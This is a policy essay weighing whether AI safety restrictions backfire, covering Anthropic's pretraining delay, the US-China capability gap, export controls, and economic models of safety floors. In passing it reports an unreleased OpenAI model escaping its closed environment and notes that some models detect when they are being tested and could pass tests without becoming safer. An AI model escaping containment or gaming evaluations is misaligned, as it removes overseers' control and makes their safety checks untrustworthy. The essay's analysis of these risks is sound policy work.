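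Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks the delay will make very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. His median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) is that it will set dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown, so he has some reason to find this one inadequate. But Anthropic's other research continues, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei himself expects that research to make up for part of the delay.

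If Lifland is right, Anthropic will recover nearly all of the six weeks. That would support the claim that companies can return to their old path after a short delay in one part of their work, but it would not support the claim that they overshoot it, or show that they could recover from a pause in all their work. His estimate comes from a model of AI progress, and nobody has yet observed the outcome.

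Even a full six-week loss would be hard to detect, because it would lower a model's score on the index by only about 1.7 points, and a new model can easily score a couple of points above or below the trend line. Anthropic is also moving well over 100 staff from improving its models' capabilities to safety and related work, according to UA.News. If its next model scores below the trend, we will not be able to tell how much of the shortfall came from the delay and how much from the transfers.

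We cannot be sure what Anthropic would have done without the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that no outsider saw the original schedule and that Anthropic kept releasing products that autumn. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. There is some evidence against this, since Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already told investors, in its stock market listing documents, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. Because a false statement there would carry legal risk, even this critic believes that Anthropic delayed something.

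A company could make a future pause much more informative by giving an independent evaluator its training schedule beforehand. The evaluator could then measure unreleased models before the pause, at its end and several times afterwards. A jump might appear in those results months before it appeared in any public product.

### When the old trend is a poor guide

Anyone who extends a trend line assumes that whatever produced past progress will keep working the same way. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) thinks this is often reasonable for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but very misleading for tasks it cannot do at all. He reproduces a 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could do, which omits programming, mathematics and image generation. All three seemed central to AI by 2025. Someone who fitted a line to the abilities in the table could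 have predicted progress on each of those abilities well and still missed most of what happened.

This matters for the overhang argument because today's models may lack the most dangerous abilities. The calculations above assume that models become dangerous at a known level of effective compute. If a dangerous ability appears suddenly at an unexpected level, the index could stay on its old trend during and after a pause even though the danger had changed greatly.

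AI is also starting to speed up AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for wanting a slowdown, one of which is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, but METR is a nonprofit, and both accounts describe faster progress. If so, a line fitted to data from before the summer would underestimate how capable AI would become without a pause.

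Suppose AI doubles the rate at which methods improve in the second year, but only if companies can train stronger models. Without a cap, efficiency would rise about 23-fold over the two years instead of 8-fold, and effective compute would reach about 450 times today's level. With the cap, research would continue at its old speed. When the cap ended, companies could still increase their largest training run 20-fold, but effective compute would reach only 160 times today's level. That is about a third of what they would have had without the cap, but an analyst using the old trend line would think they had caught up completely.

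This makes it less likely that a pause would leave AI more capable than it would have been without one, because the paused companies also miss the extra research that stronger models would have done. But it makes the concern about speed more serious, because the first large training run after the cap ended might produce a model good enough to speed up research, and progress after that could be much faster than anything in the earlier data.

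## Whether restrictions hand the lead to less careful developers

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses stopped only the companies that chose them, and a law stops only the companies it reaches. Critics of both expect everyone else to keep going. This is displacement again, like crime moving to the next street or factories moving to a country without a carbon tax, and it becomes a backfire argument if the developers who keep going are more dangerous. The argument has five links:

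1. The restriction slows some developers.
2. Others are able to continue.
3. Those others gain ground.
4. They are less careful.
5. The danger they add exceeds the danger that the restriction removes.

People make the argument about American states that regulate AI, about China, and about the export controls that are meant to hold China back.

### Companies leaving a regulated state

California's SB 1047 would have made companies that spent over $100 million on training a model write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. OpenAI told the sponsor in August 2024 that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

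Other critics had different complaints, some of which the law professor Peter Salib lists in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), a commentary on a similar New York bill, the RAISE Act. He says Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein thought that SB 1047's requirements were too vague, that California lacked the resources to enforce them, and that they might burden small open-source developers more than big companies. Salib, who is himself sceptical of most AI regulation, replies that such objections fit almost any law, because every law has some vague terms and every regulator has a limited budget.

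The prediction that companies would leave is more specific, so we can check it. A company gains by leaving only if it escapes the law. SB 1047 would have covered companies doing business in California wherever they had their offices, so a company that moved to Texas would still have been covered unless it gave up its California customers. Complying would also have cost little compared with the business at stake. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, required large developers to publish a safety plan and use "appropriate" safeguards, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million. Few companies that can afford a $100 million training run would leave New York to avoid those requirements.

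California passed a lighter law, SB 53, in 2025. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law has not stopped a Californian company from leading the industry. In November 2026, the highest-scoring public model on a widely used index was Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The model's developer, Anthropic, is based in San Francisco.

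This is only weak evidence against the prediction about SB 1047, because SB 53 imposes no general duty to take reasonable care and gives companies much less reason to leave. The other state laws are too new to provide evidence. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026), and Illinois's SB 315 is also recent. Once there is more to measure, it would be better to count the companies that move their research staff out of a state with a new law, or stop selling a product there, than to count training runs in California, since companies were already training models in other states before SB 53.

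Companies' own statements about leaving are also a poor guide. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that the company might leave the European Union if its rules were too strict, but it stayed. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43 per cent of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Founders can consider a move without committing to one, and those who want lighter rules have a reason to say they are considering it. Both examples come from *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the most detailed argument against the idea that countries must give up AI safety rules to stay ahead. Abiri, who teaches law in China, also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weakness in technology mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets.

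### How far behind China is

The argument is more serious when it concerns a rival country, because no American state law can make China's developers slow down. How much the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends partly on how far ahead it is.

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Many Chinese companies publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the models. People therefore often use the gap between *open-weight* and closed models as a rough measure of China's position, although some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

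| Comparison | Period | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
| Best Chinese and American models | October 2026 | LiveBench | 3% |
| Best Chinese and American models | November 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 28% |
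| Best open-weight and closed models | 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index v1 | 3 months, or 8% |

The two percentages for the gap between Chinese and American models are about a month apart, and anyone could pick the one that suited their argument. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports the smaller one, from a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst. DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks, and Anthropic's scored 83.4. The same analyst put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. The larger percentage comes from scores in Tom's Hardware of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

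The percentage gap between two models' scores on a test depends heavily on how hard the test is. If both can answer most of the questions, their scores will be close even if one is much better at harder work. The Artificial Analysis index had also just changed its methods, and some of the new tests lowered the Chinese models' scores.

Gaps in months are easier to compare with the delay a rule would cause, but they too depend on how the gap is defined. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, but GPT-5, which scored only 1.6 points less than Kimi, was already more than eight months old. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that the answer depends on whether one counts from the next model above or the next model below,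 and prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and compare the lines. Epoch's figures also depend on the method. It estimates that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so the 8-point gap between open and closed models represents about seven months of ordinary progress, although Epoch's own count is four months.

The gap also depends on when we measure it. The engineer Sebastian Raschka has tracked open-weight models since 2024 on one fixed version of an index, so changes in method don't affect the comparison. A Japanese summary of his work, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, reports that open-weight models were generally two to six months behind on the day they came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out since. Measuring only on release days therefore understates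 the usual gap.

It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the gap between open and closed models had grown slightly from the three months that Epoch reported the previous October. Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the American lead over China on one popular ranking fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The next edition put the lead at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Tom's Hardware expects the gap to widen to as much as nine months.

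Companies' own claims deserve the least weight. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Zhipu said its GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's combined results from several such tests and found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model but scored only as well as the best closed models had six or seven months before.

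Overall, China is probably several months behind, and nobody has good evidence that it has overtaken the United States or fallen years behind.

### How much delay would lose the lead

Whether a seven-month American lead over China would last depends on what a rule slows down. If a safety review delays each American release by two months but lets research continue, the lead in released models falls to about five months and stays there. A rule that slows research itself does more damage, because the loss grows. If American progress runs at 90 per cent of its usual speed and Chinese progress does not change, the lead shrinks by 1.2 months a year and lasts almost six years. If American progress stops completely, the lead lasts seven months.

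Chinese progress might also slow, as the AI Futures Project expects, if Chinese companies had weaker American models to copy. The usual way to copy a model is *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers. Tom's Hardware says many people credit distillation for China's rapid progress, though several Chinese companies deny it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* also argues that distillation is not the main reason Chinese companies keep up. If that is right, an American slowdown would hold China back less than the AI Futures Project expects, and the American lead would shrink faster.

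An American slowdown could also send researchers to China, as a ban sends them to India and Australia in 1a3orn's story. Qian considers this unlikely in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much and have less computing power for experiments than American ones. But these researchers stayed while American companies were growing quickly, so the figures are weaker evidence of what they would do if the government stopped the work that attracted them.

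### Abiri's case against deregulation

Abiri says the case for giving up safety rules to win the AI race depends on three claims, all of which he thinks are false: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that winning adds more to national security than hurried, lightly regulated AI takes away.

On whether a lead would last, he argues that rivals copy any advance within months. Falling costs, published research, leaks and researchers who change jobs spread ideas quickly. Epoch's figures suggest he is right about individual advances but wrong if he means that the United States cannot stay ahead. Chinese developers have repeatedly matched American models, but by then American developers had better ones.

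Both sides can also use the shortness of the lead in their favor. Abiri argues that an advantage of a few months is not worth abandoning safety for. His opponents can answer that even a modest delay could erase a lead that short.

Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow companies down is weaker. IBM reported that new data standards cut the time it spent clearing data by about 60 per cent, but these were standards for tracking where data comes from, so we can infer little from them about the time and money needed to test a model for dangerous abilities. Abiri also cites Britain's "regulatory sandbox", in which financial companies try new products under supervision. Companies in the sandbox got approval 40 per cent faster than under the regulator's ordinary process, which shows that one form of regulation is faster than another, not that regulated companies are faster than unregulated ones.

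One of his own examples suggests that AI rules can cause long delays. To show that China regulates AI too, he reports that the search company Baidu held back its chatbot for about six months while officials assessed it. If every American model were delayed that long and no Chinese model were, the delay would use up nearly all of an average lead. He adds that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. So the delay depends a great deal on how the government runs the review.

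The main disagreement is about security. Vice President JD Vance warned in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that President Biden's order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Abiri answers that racing gives adversaries the same dangerous abilities a few months later and removes the rules that would have limited the damage. He argues that deregulation would lead to more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control.

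Abiri's opponents have a good reply, which is that a lead gives defenders time to prepare for cyberattacks. If the best open-weight models are six or seven months behind on hacking, American companies and agencies have that long to find and fix flaws with the stronger closed models before anyone can download a model that exploits them. Abiri accepts that giving up safety rules might be rational if a year's lead let a country secure its critical infrastructure. But a lead helps defenders only if they can use the models and nobody steals them. Rules about testing and security can protect that advantage even if they shorten the lead a little.

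### Whether export controls strengthen China

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's progress in AI by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to it. Critics say the controls will backfire because they have pushed China to build a chip industry that will eventually make it stronger. This argument matters to supporters of AI safety rules because a larger American lead would leave more time for caution.

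Abiri makes the critics' case with DeepSeek, which trained a model comparable to one of OpenAI's best for a reported $6 million on H800 chips, a weakened type that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. He notes that the full cost of development was probably much higher. He also cites John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who argued that the export controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use scarce computing power more efficiently. A Hoover Institution review of Cold War export controls found no substantial evidence that they had much effect on Soviet technology. Two recent developments also support the critics. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, and Bloomberg Intelligence partly credits China's progress to researchers who have learned to adapt models to Chinese hardware.

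Abiri also relies on a study of thirty semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. He takes this as a sign that the controls strengthened competitors, but he does not say how many of the companies were Chinese. If most were American companies that had lost Chinese customers, the study suggests that the controls did little harm to American research, which would support the case for the controls.

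Defenders of the controls can point to the gap between Chinese and American chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion calculations a second in a low-precision format often used for AI. Nvidia's Rubin chip can do 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the type of work, and moves data to and from its memory about five times as fast. Abiri himself reports that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. Qian argues that China's shortage of advanced chips and memory limits its computing power, and that its abundant electricity cannot make up for the shortage.

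Recent events also suggest the controls matter when officials enforce them. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. After the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting, Zhipu reportedly delayed some releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

For the controls to backfire, the extra chips that China makes because of them must provide more computing power than the foreign chips it loses. Suppose that in one year without controls, China would have imported a million Rubin chips and made a million Ascend chips. At 35 against 2, each Rubin has the computing power of about 17 Ascends. With no imports, China would have to make more than 18 million Ascends to end up with more computing power than it would have had without controls. These quantities are hypothetical, but they show why rapid growth at Huawei is not enough to prove that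 the controls backfired.

Some of that growth would also have happened without the 2022 controls. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in technology a goal the following year. A critic should attribute to the controls only the growth beyond what would have happened without them. The same applies to better software, since Chinese engineers had good reasons to save computing power even before the controls limited which chips they could buy.

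The controls could still backfire later. China loses the foreign chips immediately, while its own industry may take many years to replace them. If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, the controls will probably have left China with less computing power then. If it takes fifteen years, China might by then have a chip industry that it would not have built if it could have kept buying from Nvidia, and the United States would have lost its influence over China's supply.

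Bloomberg's analyst concluded from DeepSeek's progress that the controls may not be very useful, which is a futility objection. But China's progress could have been even faster without them.

### Whether rivals are less careful

When restrictions help other developers gain ground, the world becomes more dangerous only if those developers are less careful than the restricted ones. Critics often assume that Chinese developers are less careful. Abiri calls the idea that China leaves AI developers alone "largely a myth". Since 2023 companies there have had to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Abiri cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who describes the rules as "quite heavy-handed".

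These rules show that the Chinese government can restrain its companies, but not that it restrains the most dangerous work. They require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and they apply only to products for the public. A company could obey all of them while training a model that tries to escape the company's control, as long as it did not release the model.

Publishing weights may be a better reason to worry. Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot recall it or stop people from removing its safeguards. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, though some American companies publish weights too. One founder of Zhipu, a Chinese developer, wants to open the most advanced capabilities to as many people as possible. If American rules slowed closed models and moved users to open ones, misuse would probably become harder to prevent, but misuse is a different danger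 from losing control of AI.

American developers are not very safe either. OpenAI's pause in August came after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. The claim that Chinese companies are less careful is mostly a guess unless we compare how well companies in both countries contain their models, how securely they store the weights and what they do when a test goes badly.

The less careful rival could also be American. A national law that applies to every large developer removes this problem within the country, while a voluntary promise restrains only the companies that make it. The risk of handing the lead to less careful developers is therefore a stronger objection to one company's promise than to a law.

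### How fear of displacement can cause a race

Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development for roughly this reason. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for the safeguards its models need, committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 removed that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's report on the change, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), gives the motive in its title. If Anthropic stopped while others were close behind, it would lose its place at the frontier, and another developer would build dangerous AI at about the same time.

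The reasoning is sound if the competitors would continue and are less careful. But the exception is very large. Dario Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have a significant lead. If every company adopted the same condition, a dangerous model might not make any of them pause, even if they all wanted to. Anthropic later delayed its next round of pretraining by six weeks, so the new policy does not rule out slowing down voluntarily, but outsiders can no longer rely on a pause.

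Governments reason in the same way. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, and should therefore keep that lead as large as possible. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the anxiety comes less from measured capabilities than from other worries about China, including its electricity, data and engineers. When one worry weakens, another can take its place, so "get ahead first" can become a permanent argument against slowing down.

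Abiri describes a similar pattern in Beijing, which presents AI as a contest it must win. The final version of China's 2023 rules dropped a plan to license every service in advance. Both governments resist binding international limits because each fears they would restrain it more than its rival.

This belief can be self-fulfilling. Suppose the American government estimates the chance of a national disaster (either a catastrophe or a crushing defeat by China) as follows.

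| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States slows down** | 4% | 15% |
| **The United States races** | 8% | 12% |

If the United States is sure whether China will slow down or race, it should do the same. If it is unsure, then on these figures slowing down is the better choice only if the chance that China will slow down is above 43 per cent. Suppose China faces the same choice, and each government puts the other's chance of slowing down at 30 per cent. Both will race, and each will face a 12 per cent chance of disaster instead of the 4 per cent it would face if both slowed down. Each will also take the other's racing as proof that it was right to race.

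Qian's criticism is strongest in a situation like this, where exaggerated claims about the other side change what both sides do. It is weaker if a country would gain by racing even when its rival slows down. If the 8 per cent in the table were 3 per cent, the United States would do better to race no matter what it expected China to do. Reassurance would not be enough then, and the two countries would need an agreement that each could verify and enforce.

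### Whether events have refuted the worry

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* leaves out the worry about slowing safety-minded developers, which it says "feels somewhat falsified". One reason was that Anthropic had taken the lead, and another was that people worried less about China passing the United States than they had a year or two earlier. The piece adds that safety advocates now have less influence relative to the other forces in AI, so they can do less to slow anyone down.

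Anthropic's success is some evidence that caution does not slow a company down much. Suppose three companies are otherwise equal. If safety work slows a company only a little, the most careful one has a one in three chance of leading. If safety work slows it a lot, the chance might be one in ten. The careful company is then about three times as likely to lead in the first case as in the second. But real companies differ in other ways, and Anthropic may lead because it has better researchers or chose its products well.

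But Anthropic's lead doesn't show what would happen to a careful company that stopped. Anthropic reached the front without a long pause, and along the way it gave up its promise to pause. Its six-week delay is too short and too recent to settle whether stopping would make a company lose its lead. So the evidence counts against the claim that ordinary safety work makes a company fall behind, but we can infer little from it about a long halt by one company or one country.

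The second reason is about how worried people are, which can change even when the facts don't. One impressive Chinese release could raise concern again, as DeepSeek's success did in early 2025. Epoch's measurements are better evidence, and they show a persistent American lead. But the United States has not slowed down much over the period they cover, so they cannot show that it would keep its lead if it slowed down substantially.

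### Which links the evidence supports

We can estimate how much a rule must increase a rival's chance of winning the race before it backfires. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe depends on who first builds very powerful AI. If an American developer is first, the risk is 10 per cent. Without the rule, a Chinese developer has a 10 per cent chance of being first. The table shows how high the Chinese developer's chance must rise for the rule to do more harm than good.

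| Risk if China is first | Strict rule cuts the American risk from 10% to 6% | Light rule cuts it from 10% to 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cannot backfire | Cannot backfire |
| 15% | Above 50% | Above 25% |
| 30% | Above 25% | Above 14% |

A strict rule can do more good than harm even if it shifts the race heavily toward a rival, as long as that rival is only slightly more dangerous. A light rule can offset only a smaller shift, though it will usually cause less of one.

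There is good evidence that Chinese developers can continue if American ones slow down, and that they are close enough to gain ground from a delay of several months. There is only weak evidence that companies will leave a state that passes a law like SB 53, or that a few weeks of testing would end the United States' lead. The evidence that Chinese developers are less careful is mixed, and it is stronger for misuse of open-weight models than for loss of control. Nobody has shown that their gaining ground would add more danger than a well-designed rule removes. The critics' case is strongest against a long halt by a single country or company, because the halt could outlast its lead and nothing would restrain the developers who overtook it.

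## How regulated firms and agencies can defeat a rule's purpose

A rule can also fail when companies stay and obey it. They may cut back on safety work the rule does not require, and the agency that enforces it may begin to pursue other goals. 1a3orn presented such worries as stories. Researchers have since examined two of them more closely, using a mathematical model for one and data on a European privacy law for the other.

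### A floor that lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes two companies that build a product together. A general developer, such as OpenAI, makes an AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. In the simplest version of the paper's economic model, customers pay only for safety, and the companies share the revenue in proportions they agree in advance.

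The regulator first announces a *floor*, a minimum level of safety, for one company or both. The general developer then brings the product to a safety level g, at a cost of g². The specialist raises that level to a final level s, at a cost of (s − g)². Squaring makes each extra step towards safety more expensive than the last. If revenue equals s and the companies split it equally, the general developer earns s/2 − g² and the specialist earns s/2 − (s − g)².

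Without a floor, the specialist adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. It adds the same amount no matter how safe the product already is. The general developer also adds 0.25, for the same reason. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, a level the product already exceeds. The general developer can then do nothing and leave the specialist to reach the floor alone. The specialist accepts this because it still earns 0.0049, while leaving the market would earn it nothing. The general developer earns 0.245 without spending anything, which is more than 0.1875. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

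In Laufer and colleagues' proof, the companies renegotiate their revenue split once they know about the floor. The general developer ends up with 88 per cent of the revenue and does half the safety work, but the product still reaches only 0.49.

We can use the same formulas to see what other floors would do if the split stays equal. Laufer and colleagues give the first and last rows of the table, and we calculated the rest.

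| Floor on specialist | Floor on general developer | General developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 | None | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 | None | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | None | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
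| 1.00 | None | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

By this calculation, floors between 0.375 and 0.5 backfire. Below 0.375, the general developer earns more by investing as before. Above 0.5, the floor requires a safer product than the companies would otherwise have made. Floors just above 0.375 are the worst, cutting safety by a quarter, whereas a floor of 0.49 cuts it by only 2 per cent.

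The companies would have met a floor below 0.5 anyway, so it has no direct effect, and any net harm from its side effects makes it backfire. The range of floors that backfire is narrower if the general developer gets a smaller share of the revenue, because it would spend less on safety without a floor and so has less to save. If it gets a fifth, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire.

### Floors on both companies

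Laufer and colleagues also found that suitable floors on both companies can make the product safer and each company more profitable. A floor of 1 on the specialist alone doubles safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. If the general developer must also reach 0.5, the product is just as safe and each company earns 0.25, which is more than either earned without regulation.

The companies could not reach this outcome by promising each other to invest more. If the general developer invested 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.25 by keeping its promise to add another 0.5, but 0.3125 by adding only its usual 0.25. The general developer would earn only 0.125 if the specialist broke its promise, so it would not invest 0.5 in the first place. With floors on both companies, each can rely on the other to invest the required amount.

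This gives companies a reason to ask for regulation even when, as in this model, they have no competitors to shut out. However, the general developer would earn even more, 0.414, if a high floor applied only to the specialist. When a large AI developer says it supports regulation, it helps to ask which companies it wants regulated.

### Whether real companies behave this way

A model can prove that backfire is possible and identify conditions that produce it, but it cannot show how often those conditions occur. Laufer accepts this limit in his article about the work, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), where he writes that the model does not measure any existing law. He also explains that a "weak" rule means a floor at or below the level companies would have reached anyway.

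The word has a different meaning in Dickens (2026), *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, which considers light rules such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Dickens wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe, but he thinks these rules do more good than harm. Many of them apply to large developers, so the warning about floors that apply only to specialists is not an objection to those.

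Tsoy (2026) built a similar model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* and found no backfire. In it, one developer sells access to an AI model to several competing companies, which bear the cost when the model causes an accident. A safety floor below the level those companies would choose has no effect. A higher floor never reduces anyone's investment in safety, although a very strict one might drive companies out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

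The formulas suggest a more specific reason. Tsoy's companies make up for whatever safety work the developer leaves undone, so the developer can rely on them even without a rule. Laufer's specialist adds the same amount of safety work whatever the developer does, until a floor forces it to compensate for the developer's neglect. We could find out which assumption is more realistic by checking whether companies that build on AI models do more testing when the model they buy is less safe. If they do, a weak floor will probably change little.

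To estimate how likely a rule is to backfire, we would also need to know how safe products would be without it, how much more customers pay for safer products, and how easily specialists can switch to another developer. The most direct evidence of backfire would be a fall in general developers' safety work after a rule for specialists took effect, especially at the developers that sell most to the regulated industries.

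Neither model applies well to the danger of losing control of AI. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. Laufer and colleagues assume that a specialist's work can replace the general developer's, but a company that makes hospital software cannot stop a model from escaping during training. If a rule for specialists made general developers less careful, it could increase that danger much more than the fall from 0.5 to 0.49 suggests. But developers have other reasons to prevent an escape, including their own safety, and new rules for specialists would not remove those reasons.

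### Compliance work and safety research

When a company moves safety researchers to compliance work, as in 1a3orn's story about Alice, the effect on safety depends on how useful that work is, whether the company hires more people, and what less careful companies do because of the rule.

Suppose a careful company has 100 safety researchers and a careless one has 5. A new rule requires each company to have 15 people doing compliance work, which is half as useful for safety as research. If the careful company moves 15 researchers to compliance instead of hiring, it loses the equivalent of 7.5 researchers. The careless company moves all 5 of its researchers to compliance and hires 10 more people, which raises its safety work from the equivalent of 5 researchers to 7.5. Together the companies have lost the equivalent of 5 researchers, so the rule has backfired.

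If the careful company hires just five people to share the compliance work, the gain and the loss cancel out. If it hires more, the rule helps. Good safety researchers are scarce, but much of this work needs lawyers and administrators instead. A large developer can also move people from other teams, as Anthropic is doing. The example probably also understates the rule's benefit, because the first few people to work on safety at a careless company are likely to find more serious faults than the last few at a careful one.

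An evaluator could test whether a law diverts safety staff from research to compliance by recording the hours they spend on each before and after it takes effect. A rise in paperwork alone would not establish harm, so the evaluator would also have to check whether research had fallen and whether the compliance work had found faults the company would otherwise have missed.

Dickens notes that a law requiring developers to publish safety plans and follow them may lead them to publish plans that promise almost nothing. He also worries that companies will train their models for any required test. A model could then pass without becoming safer, and some models already detect when they are being tested. A regulator can reduce these problems by specifying the minimum a plan must contain and keeping some tests secret, but this gives the agency more discretion, and some critics fear agencies more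 than companies.

### Tabarrok's argument

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) argues that people who fear AI should not want governments to control it. He thinks governments have strong incentives to plan only as far as the next election, to compete militarily with each other, and to favour small, well-organised groups over everyone else. Most of the harm from human extinction would fall outside any one country and after today's officials had left their jobs, so he expects governments to neglect it. He expects them to restrict private AI while building military AI, which would speed up the most dangerous uses relative to the rest. He compares this with nuclear technology, where governments held back civilian power but raced each other to build weapons.

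He also thinks that persuading politicians can be dangerous, because they may use the fear of AI for other purposes. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

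Tabarrok's main precedent is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires American federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. The environmental movement of the 1970s won this law and several others, and he thinks AI safety campaigners could hope for little more success than that. But he complains, as 1a3orn does, that the Act's exemptions favour oil and gas over renewable energy. He adds that they favour motorways over high-speed railways. The Act's procedures are also a much heavier burden for a small clean-energy company than for Shell. He thinks the law now seriously hinders efforts to cut carbon emissions, and that laws requiring permits for AI models could similarly hinder AI safety.

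Other critics cite the delays the Act has caused. *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI* says that the Act held up the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline in the 1970s, and a dam that took from 1967 to 1979 to finish, partly because of a small animal. The dam is a weaker example, because the famous court case about that animal, a fish called the snail darter, was fought under a different law, the Endangered Species Act. The pipeline is a better example, but there the Act delayed an oil project. If Tabarrok is right that the Act now favours the oil industry, the industry must have won that advantage later, which would fit his claim that organised groups gradually bend a law to suit themselves.

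### Replies to Tabarrok

A forum user called tlevin answered that Tabarrok had shown only that governments tend to regulate badly by default, not that campaigning for a particular AI rule does more harm than good. For that, Tabarrok would have to show that failures like the environmental review law are more common than successes, or more relevant to AI. As successes, tlevin listed the Clean Air Act, the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-damaging chemicals, and a law on company accounts. These examples are hand-picked too, so they don't show how often regulation succeeds or fails either.

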